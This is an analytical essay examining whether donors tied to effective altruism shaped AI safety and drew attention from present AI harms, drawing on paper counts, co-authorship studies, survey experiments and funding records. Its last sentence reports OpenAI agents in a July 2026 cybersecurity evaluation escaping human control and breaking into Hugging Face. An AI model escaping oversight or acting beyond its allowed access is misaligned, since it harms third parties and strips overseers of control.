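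Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in November 2026, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. That is more than a hundred times what the company had raised by the time of Gebru's essay, so Tallinn's and Bankman-Fried's money is now a very small part of what investors have put in. But the sale could also produce a new generation of donors. Fortune reported in October that the seven founders, some of whom have long-standing ties to EA, have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares. At the company's value after its first day of trading, about $1.75 trillion, a founder who owned 1 per cent could give away $14 billion, enough to fund AI safety at the 2024 rate for over a century. How much of the founders' money will go to AI safety is unknown, but Gebru's worry about donors may be more justified in the next few years than it was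 in 2022.

### How the community grew

*Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, by Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues (2024), is the most detailed study of what the donors' money helped to build. They argue that people interested in EA, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of deciding what is true. They examined four areas where its members meet or produce knowledge: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the method as ethnography.

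Ahmed and colleagues illustrate the process with an imaginary student who worries about the ethics of AI, joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and takes a job at a company that builds language models. In the evenings, the student reads safety papers on the same forums that shaped their career choice. On the *Overthink* philosophy podcast episode "AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed", Ahmed added that the community has its own charities, think tanks and polling organisations, and that members often build on one another's work before anyone has reviewed it.

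This is good evidence that the donors paid for a connected community as well as for separate projects. It doesn't suggest that the members are insincere. Ahmed told Overthink that most interviewees were "very earnest" and that some didn't consider themselves effective altruists. (The team was also running a second study, of people who work on alignment, according to Princeton CITP, so some of these interviews may belong to that one.)

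However, the study can't show how unusual the community is, because Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine parallel groups such as AI ethics in depth. Many academic fields have their own forums, prizes and informal networks. The team also defined their subject partly by its interest in EA and existential risk, which would leave out a safety engineer who cares about neither. Ahmed said they began by looking at the FTX Future Fund, which was likely to lead them to people with EA connections. The paper appeared in the same special issue of *First Monday* as Gebru and Torres's, and the issue's contributors reviewed one another's work, so the two papers are not fully independent.

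### Whether the donors are one group

Funding amounts to capture only if the funders have a different aim from the field's, they supply a large share of its money, the field changes direction after the money arrives, and nothing else explains the change better.

Several critics doubt that "TESCREAL" describes a group with a common aim. James Hughes, who runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a postdoctoral researcher, replied to Gebru and Torres in 2023 with *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. They argued that the acronym encourages people to draw connections the way conspiracy theorists do, and that it ignores the progressive wing of each philosophy. They repeated the objection on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025). Torres told Hendrix that left-wing transhumanists exist but, unlike the libertarian strain, had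 little influence on the race to AGI. That answer is enough to defend the claim about funding, because if Tallinn and Bankman-Fried paid for the field, it doesn't matter that some transhumanists are socialists.

Brennan raises a more damaging objection, which is that Gebru and Torres put people with opposing views on AI development in the same bundle. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen, a venture capitalist, thinks that delay causes deaths. In the Truthdig essay, Torres again replies that "doomers" and enthusiasts want much the same future. Andreessen described himself as a "TESCREAList" on Twitter for a while. Brennan agrees that the label brings out assumptions the two sides share, but complains that Torres treats people who hold one of the beliefs as if they held them all.

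The shared vision may help explain why people want to build AGI, but it doesn't help explain who paid for AI safety, because Andreessen and Yudkowsky would want opposite things from the field. Gebru's claim about money is stronger if it refers only to EA's donors, who did have a recognisable aim. But Brennan notes that even Open Philanthropy divides its grants between causes that help people now and causes meant to protect future generations.

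Safety researchers also object that an idea's origins don't settle whether it is true. As *Views on AI aren't binary* reports, some hold that preventing an AI catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its advocates believe. They are right, but this mainly answers the argument about eugenics. Donors can buy influence for a true idea as easily as for a false one, so the objection bears on funding only indirectly. If the danger is real, that would be a good reason for people to give money.

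Brennan's most direct reply on influence is that "all social movements" raise funds, court officials and coach people to talk to journalists. Ahmed gives one reason to think this movement is different. Asked whether the movement had a culture of disclosing its funding, as researchers paid by the tobacco industry are expected to, Ahmed told Hendrix that people on its forums had sometimes advised leaving out a project's connection to EA. Ahmed did not say how common this was, but if it was common, outsiders would have had trouble judging the donors' influence.

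### How much the money could control

The donors seem to have paid for most of the non-profit work on AI catastrophe before governments began funding it. They paid for very little of AI research as a whole, and since 2023 companies have invested far more in Anthropic than the early EA investors did.

A large share or even formal power doesn't guarantee control, either. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, two of the four directors responsible had ties to EA. The board said he had not been consistently candid with it, and did not mention EA. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days Altman was back and the two directors with EA ties were leaving the board.

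The weakest part of the case for capture is the claim that funders changed the field's direction. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) came out before Anthropic had announced any funding and a year before the Future Fund opened. It already described AI safety as a "nascent" field whose researchers feared machines would escape human control and worked on giving them the right values. The later money made the field much bigger but didn't change its purpose.

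Torres goes further, telling Hendrix that AI safety "emerged directly out of the TESCREAL movement" and writing in the Truthdig essay that longtermists "pioneered" it. If Gebru's co-author is right, the movement can't have captured AI safety, because it created the field. It might instead have captured the attention of machine learning researchers as a whole, among whom Gebru remembers such people as a fringe. Metcalf described a "very deliberate effort to change the course of science" by recruiting researchers with grants. But the biggest change in machine learning in those years was the turn to large language models, and companies that wanted to sell them provided most of the money for it.

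### ChatGPT, Hinton and Bengio

OpenAI released ChatGPT on the day Wired published Gebru's essay, less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy. The safety community had lost one of its richest donors just as the public began to take its fears seriously. Ahmed told Hendrix that the team had wondered whether the community would still exist a year later, but it grew.

Donations alone do not easily explain the growing worry about AI. Ahmed told Overthink that many sceptics on the edges of the community became worried once they saw what ChatGPT could do. Some people interviewed for *Why They're Worried* gave similar reasons, citing the speed and scale of AI's effects. Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning (training machines by trial and reward), recalled that in the early days "we did things in the lab, and it wasn't a product". He found surprising behaviour exciting then,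 but much less so once the public could use the systems.

Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton are a useful test of the capture claim because both were eminent long before they spoke of extinction, and neither needed EA's money. Torres recalled at the Truthdig event that longtermists had once struggled to interest either of them in superintelligence. At the same event, Gebru called Bengio's change of mind "unfortunate". She had known him for years, and his brother, who took the opposite view, had been her manager. In her account, Bengio talked to Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and was suddenly "in full-blown Doomer mode". She wondered whether scientists like him wanted to feel important. She attributed Hinton's views to his former student Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and to a wider merging of deep-learning researchers with the TESCREAL movement.

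Gebru attributed Hinton's and Bengio's conversions to friendship and psychology, and did not say that donors had paid for either. Both men said that AI's progress had changed their minds. When Hinton left Google in May 2023, he said he had expected machines to overtake people in 30 to 50 years or more and no longer thought so. Bengio wrote that ChatGPT had shown him he had underestimated how fast AI was advancing. These explanations fit the timing better than Gebru's, since Sutskever had helped found OpenAI more than seven years before Hinton left Google. But personal influence could still have affected how the two men interpreted what they saw.

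The timing of Bengio's funding also fits poorly with the idea that money changed his mind. Open Philanthropy gave his Montreal institute $2.4 million for AI safety research in 2017, about six years before he began to warn publicly of extinction. In 2025, two years after he changed his mind, he founded a non-profit, LawZero, with money from Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and others.

Gebru's claim about money is more plausible as an account of who was ready to advise politicians when ChatGPT appeared. Donors had spent years paying for researchers, fellowships and policy groups focused on catastrophic risks from AI. According to Ahmed and colleagues, when politicians in Europe and America became alarmed, they turned to this community for solutions. The donors had helped to determine whose advice was readily available, though they hadn't caused the alarm.

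## Whether work on present harms was displaced

The last part of Gebru's claim is that people harmed by AI today lost attention or resources. Research papers show clear relative displacement, where work on present harms becomes a smaller share of the whole, but almost no sign of absolute displacement, where the amount of that work falls. The evidence about money, legislation and public attention is thinner.

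### Counting the papers

For *Whose Safety?*, Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro collected 69,290 papers from ten conferences held between 2020 and 2025, four on machine learning, three on language processing, and three on ethics and society. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to classify it as AI safety, AI ethics, reliability or other. A second model then removed safety and ethics papers that treated the subject as a side issue, leaving 2,182 on safety and 4,226 on ethics. When Silva and Oduro repeated the first step on a sample with another company's model, its decisions to keep or drop a paper matched the original model's 98 per cent of the time.

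| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| AI safety | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| AI ethics | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |
| Ethics as a share of safety and ethics combined | 90% | 49% |

Between 2020 and 2025, ethics papers rose as a share of all papers at the conferences but fell as a share of papers on ethics or safety. The conferences accepted almost three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020, so ethics needed about 923 papers to keep its share of the total, and it had 1,213. Of the papers on either subject, ethics accounted for 318 of 352 in 2020, or 90 per cent, and 1,213 of 2,495 in 2025, or 49 per cent, when there were about as many safety papers as ethics papers.

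Safety was further ahead at the seven machine-learning and language conferences. In 2025 these accepted 1,255 safety papers and 836 ethics papers, or 6.4 and 4.2 per cent of the total. The ethics share had fallen from an earlier peak but was still above the average of about 3 per cent that Silva and Oduro's other figures imply for 2020–22. The proportion of ethics papers that appeared at the three ethics conferences dropped from 40 per cent in 2020–22 to 32 per cent in 2023–25, whereas one would expect it to have risen if safety had been crowding ethics out of the other seven.

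Research on race, which is closer to Gebru's own work, followed the same pattern. Ethics papers that focused on race rose from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025, and made up between 5 and 7 per cent of ethics research throughout.

However, "ethics" in this count covers more than the field Gebru has in mind. At NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine-learning conferences, almost half of the ethics papers are about privacy. Over six years and ten conferences, only 58 papers dealt mainly with labour and data work, 33 with environmental and societal impact, and 27 with surveillance and policing. Gebru and her allies often raise these subjects, which together make up less than 3 per cent of ethics research. The growth of safety research probably didn't cause this, because fairness and privacy dominated ethics research before that growth and kept about the same shares of it afterwards.

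Counting papers can't show how many ethics papers there would have been without the boom in safety. Some of the people who wrote those 1,282 safety papers might otherwise have studied discrimination, and some might have worked on making models faster. Finding out would require tracking individual researchers' careers and grants. If ethics did lose people to safety, the field still grew, but more slowly than it would have otherwise.

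### What counted as safety

Silva and Oduro chose a narrow definition of safety, close to the one in AI companies' safety frameworks. It covers work on aligning, interpreting or securing "highly capable" systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. A paper on an image classifier that fails in fog would be classed as reliability work instead. Few highly capable systems existed in 2020, so the number of safety papers was bound to start low.

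Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller's *Mind the Gap!* used a broader definition of safety that included robustness and explainability, and found 2,874 papers purely on safety and 2,959 purely on ethics over roughly the same period. For papers in both datasets, Silva and Oduro agreed with 81 per cent of Roytburg and Miller's ethics labels but only 27 per cent of their safety labels. The claim that safety "overtook" ethics in 2025 therefore holds for safety as the companies define it, but may not hold under the broader definition engineers use.

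The definition also affects the paper's most striking result, that none of the 2,182 safety papers names Black communities. Silva and Oduro's rules classify most research on social bias in language models as ethics, and they acknowledge that this makes the absence of race from safety "partly true by construction". A better test is the vocabulary of the 254 papers that focus on race, which they recorded separately from the classification. Only three of those papers described racial harm in the language of safety.

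Some of the others were about harm caused by safety measures. Researchers found, for example, that filters for toxic language and some alignment training disadvantage speakers of African American English, but they framed and published this work as ethics. This supports Gebru better than the totals do. Safety researchers have less reason to look for the harm a safety technique does to a group of people if they don't regard that harm as a safety problem.

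Silva and Oduro also found that 11 per cent of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, against 78 per cent of ethics papers. The comparison is a little unfair to safety papers, because Silva and Oduro didn't count catastrophic risk by itself as harm to people. A paper on preventing human extinction could therefore be left out of the 11 per cent.

Few of the papers were about extinction. Only 28 of the 2,182, or 1.3 per cent, dealt mainly with controlling untrustworthy models, scheming (a model secretly pursuing its own aims), dangerous capabilities or biological weapons. Nearly three-quarters were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training. This is evidence against the idea that fear of extinction came to dominate research, but it is weaker than it seems because Silva and Oduro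 left out workshops, preprints and company reports, where safety researchers often publish.

A paper's topic also doesn't show why somebody wrote it. One researcher might study how a model represents falsehoods because she fears a machine that lies to its makers, and another because he wants a chatbot that doesn't invent court cases, yet their abstracts could be almost identical. So 28 is too low an estimate of how many of these papers came from people worried about catastrophe, and 2,182 is surely too high.

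### Separate camps, shared problems

Roytburg and Miller also built a co-authorship network from 6,442 papers, limited to the 4,564 people who had written at least two of them. They found that 83.1 per cent of co-author ties joined people in the same camp. The split may be less stark than this suggests. By their keyword test, 51 per cent of these authors had a mixed record, but the percentages they report for each camp and for the whole network are consistent only if there are just two camps, so they seem to have left the mixed authors out or assigned each of them to a side.

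They call the links between the camps fragile because the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest paths from one camp to the other. But when they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 53 per cent, so most of the fragility comes from co-authorship in general, where a few prolific people connect everyone else.

Even a complete split between the two groups would be weak evidence of displacement, since both could grow without working together. It would matter more for the quality of the work, because each group would miss what the other already knows.

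Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the problems that AI ethics and AI safety researchers study. They used 1,770 papers from the two main ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers drawn from their earlier review and from the publications of safety organisations and researchers. Both groups worked on unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, malicious use and explaining models' decisions, often for different reasons. Ethics researchers wanted explanations that would help people contest a decision, while safety researchers wanted to prevent failures. Ethics researchers often involved affected people in their work, but safety researchers almost never did.

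Over the years, the safety papers came to resemble the ethics papers. If safety had been setting the agenda for ethics, one would expect the ethics papers to have become more like the safety papers instead. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that the resemblance may come from AI writing tools making everyone's prose more alike.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected the two samples in a way that made them almost the same size, so the samples can't show whether one field grew relative to the other. They also didn't examine funding, and they say their methods can't fully capture researchers' intentions. But the overlap shows that safety research need not come at the expense of people harmed today. For instance, both fields work on making a model "forget" part of its training data, which could remove someone's medical records as well as instructions for making a weapon.

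### What extinction headlines do to public concern

Many people who call extinction a distraction mean that it draws the public's attention away from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. Some read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the sets would differ in content but not in tone.

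The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines on participants' ratings, compared with no headlines. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

| Rating | February 2024 (3,000 people, US) | May 2024 (3,000 people, US and UK) | June 2024 (4,800 people, US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
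| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one of these results suggests distraction. In the May experiment, people who had read about extinction thought that immediate harms would matter less if they occurred. The effect narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051), and it did not appear in the larger June experiment. Participants in June also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

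*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, cites the experiments as showing that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

Her caution is justified. Five headlines are little exposure compared with years of news coverage. Ratings also don't make participants choose between the two kinds of harm, because a participant can give both a nine. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to rank harms, which does require a choice, but the published results concentrate on the ratings.

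There is some evidence that the risk of extinction does not hold the public's attention very well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health.

### Budgets and laws

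A person can worry about two things at once, but a foundation has limited money and a minister can get only so many bills through parliament. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat chatbots as human, similarly says that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

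The limited evidence on funding doesn't suggest that AI ethics lost its backers when extinction risk became news in 2023. The Ford Foundation had given Gebru's institute, DAIR, $1 million over three years in 2021. In August 2023, after the open letters calling for a pause and warning of extinction, it gave DAIR another $1.1 million over two years, a higher annual rate. It also gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. Foundations can be slow to change course, so these grants don't rule out a later decline. But AI ethics and AI safety have mostly had different donors, and if Tallinn had not funded safety research, he would probably not have given the money to DAIR.

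The record on policy is more mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 dealt with bias, privacy, fraud and job losses as well as catastrophic risks. At the British summit a few days later, three of the four round tables on risk were about subjects related to catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international and national processes were better suited to those problems. That division of labour is reasonable if the other processes get as much of ministers' time, which Gebru doubts.

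Both governments later retreated from work on present harms, but not because they feared extinction. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and Britain's institute dropped bias from its remit the next month while ministers promised growth. Silva and Oduro mention political attacks on research associated with diversity and inclusion. Those attacks may explain more of the recent loss than anything safety researchers did.

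### The argument about distraction

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk, Lauwaert and colleagues (2025) break the distraction argument into steps. Talk of extinction would have to cause certain effects, such as more hype and investment or more prominence for technology executives, and those effects would have to draw effort away from present harms. They doubt several of these links. For example, ChatGPT may have caused both the hype and the fear, and extra hype need not stop anyone from addressing bias. But they concede that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract from current harms.

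Gebru now stresses this part of the argument. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she accuses the heads of AI companies of advertising "all-knowing" systems instead of discussing faulty ones, and of lobbying to police themselves so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws. Paper counts and survey experiments provide little evidence about this accusation. Testing it would require comparing what the companies say about extinction with what they ask legislators to remove from bills.

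Gebru's account of the companies' motives is harder to test. In an interview with Duran (2026), *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, she said that the companies had been "amping up this rhetoric" ahead of share sales and defence contracts. She then said that they were also using it as an excuse *not* to sell shares. If talk of doom serves a company whether or not it sells shares, neither decision can count as evidence against her account.

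Others worry that some subjects are left out of the debate. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and AI weapons. In 2023 *Nature*'s editors had urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, the title of a reply to that editorial, sums up a common answer from people who fear extinction, that even a small chance of a large enough catastrophe deserves attention now.

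Part of the dispute is about whose danger matters, so people who agree on the paper counts and other measures of attention could still disagree about what to fund. Gebru told Duran that she asked Musk in 2015 whether climate change wasn't the real existential risk. He replied that climate change would not kill every human, but AI could. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, objects to that standard in an interview quoted in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*. She says AI already threatens low-wage workers, Black people and disabled people, and that waiting for a danger that also reaches "the most privileged person" implies that the danger to these groups doesn't matter until then. *Whose Safety?* quotes Max Tegmark's answer that once everyone is extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter".

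The line between present and future harms has also blurred. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped human control and did actual damage by breaking into Hugging Face, a real company's platform for sharing AI models.
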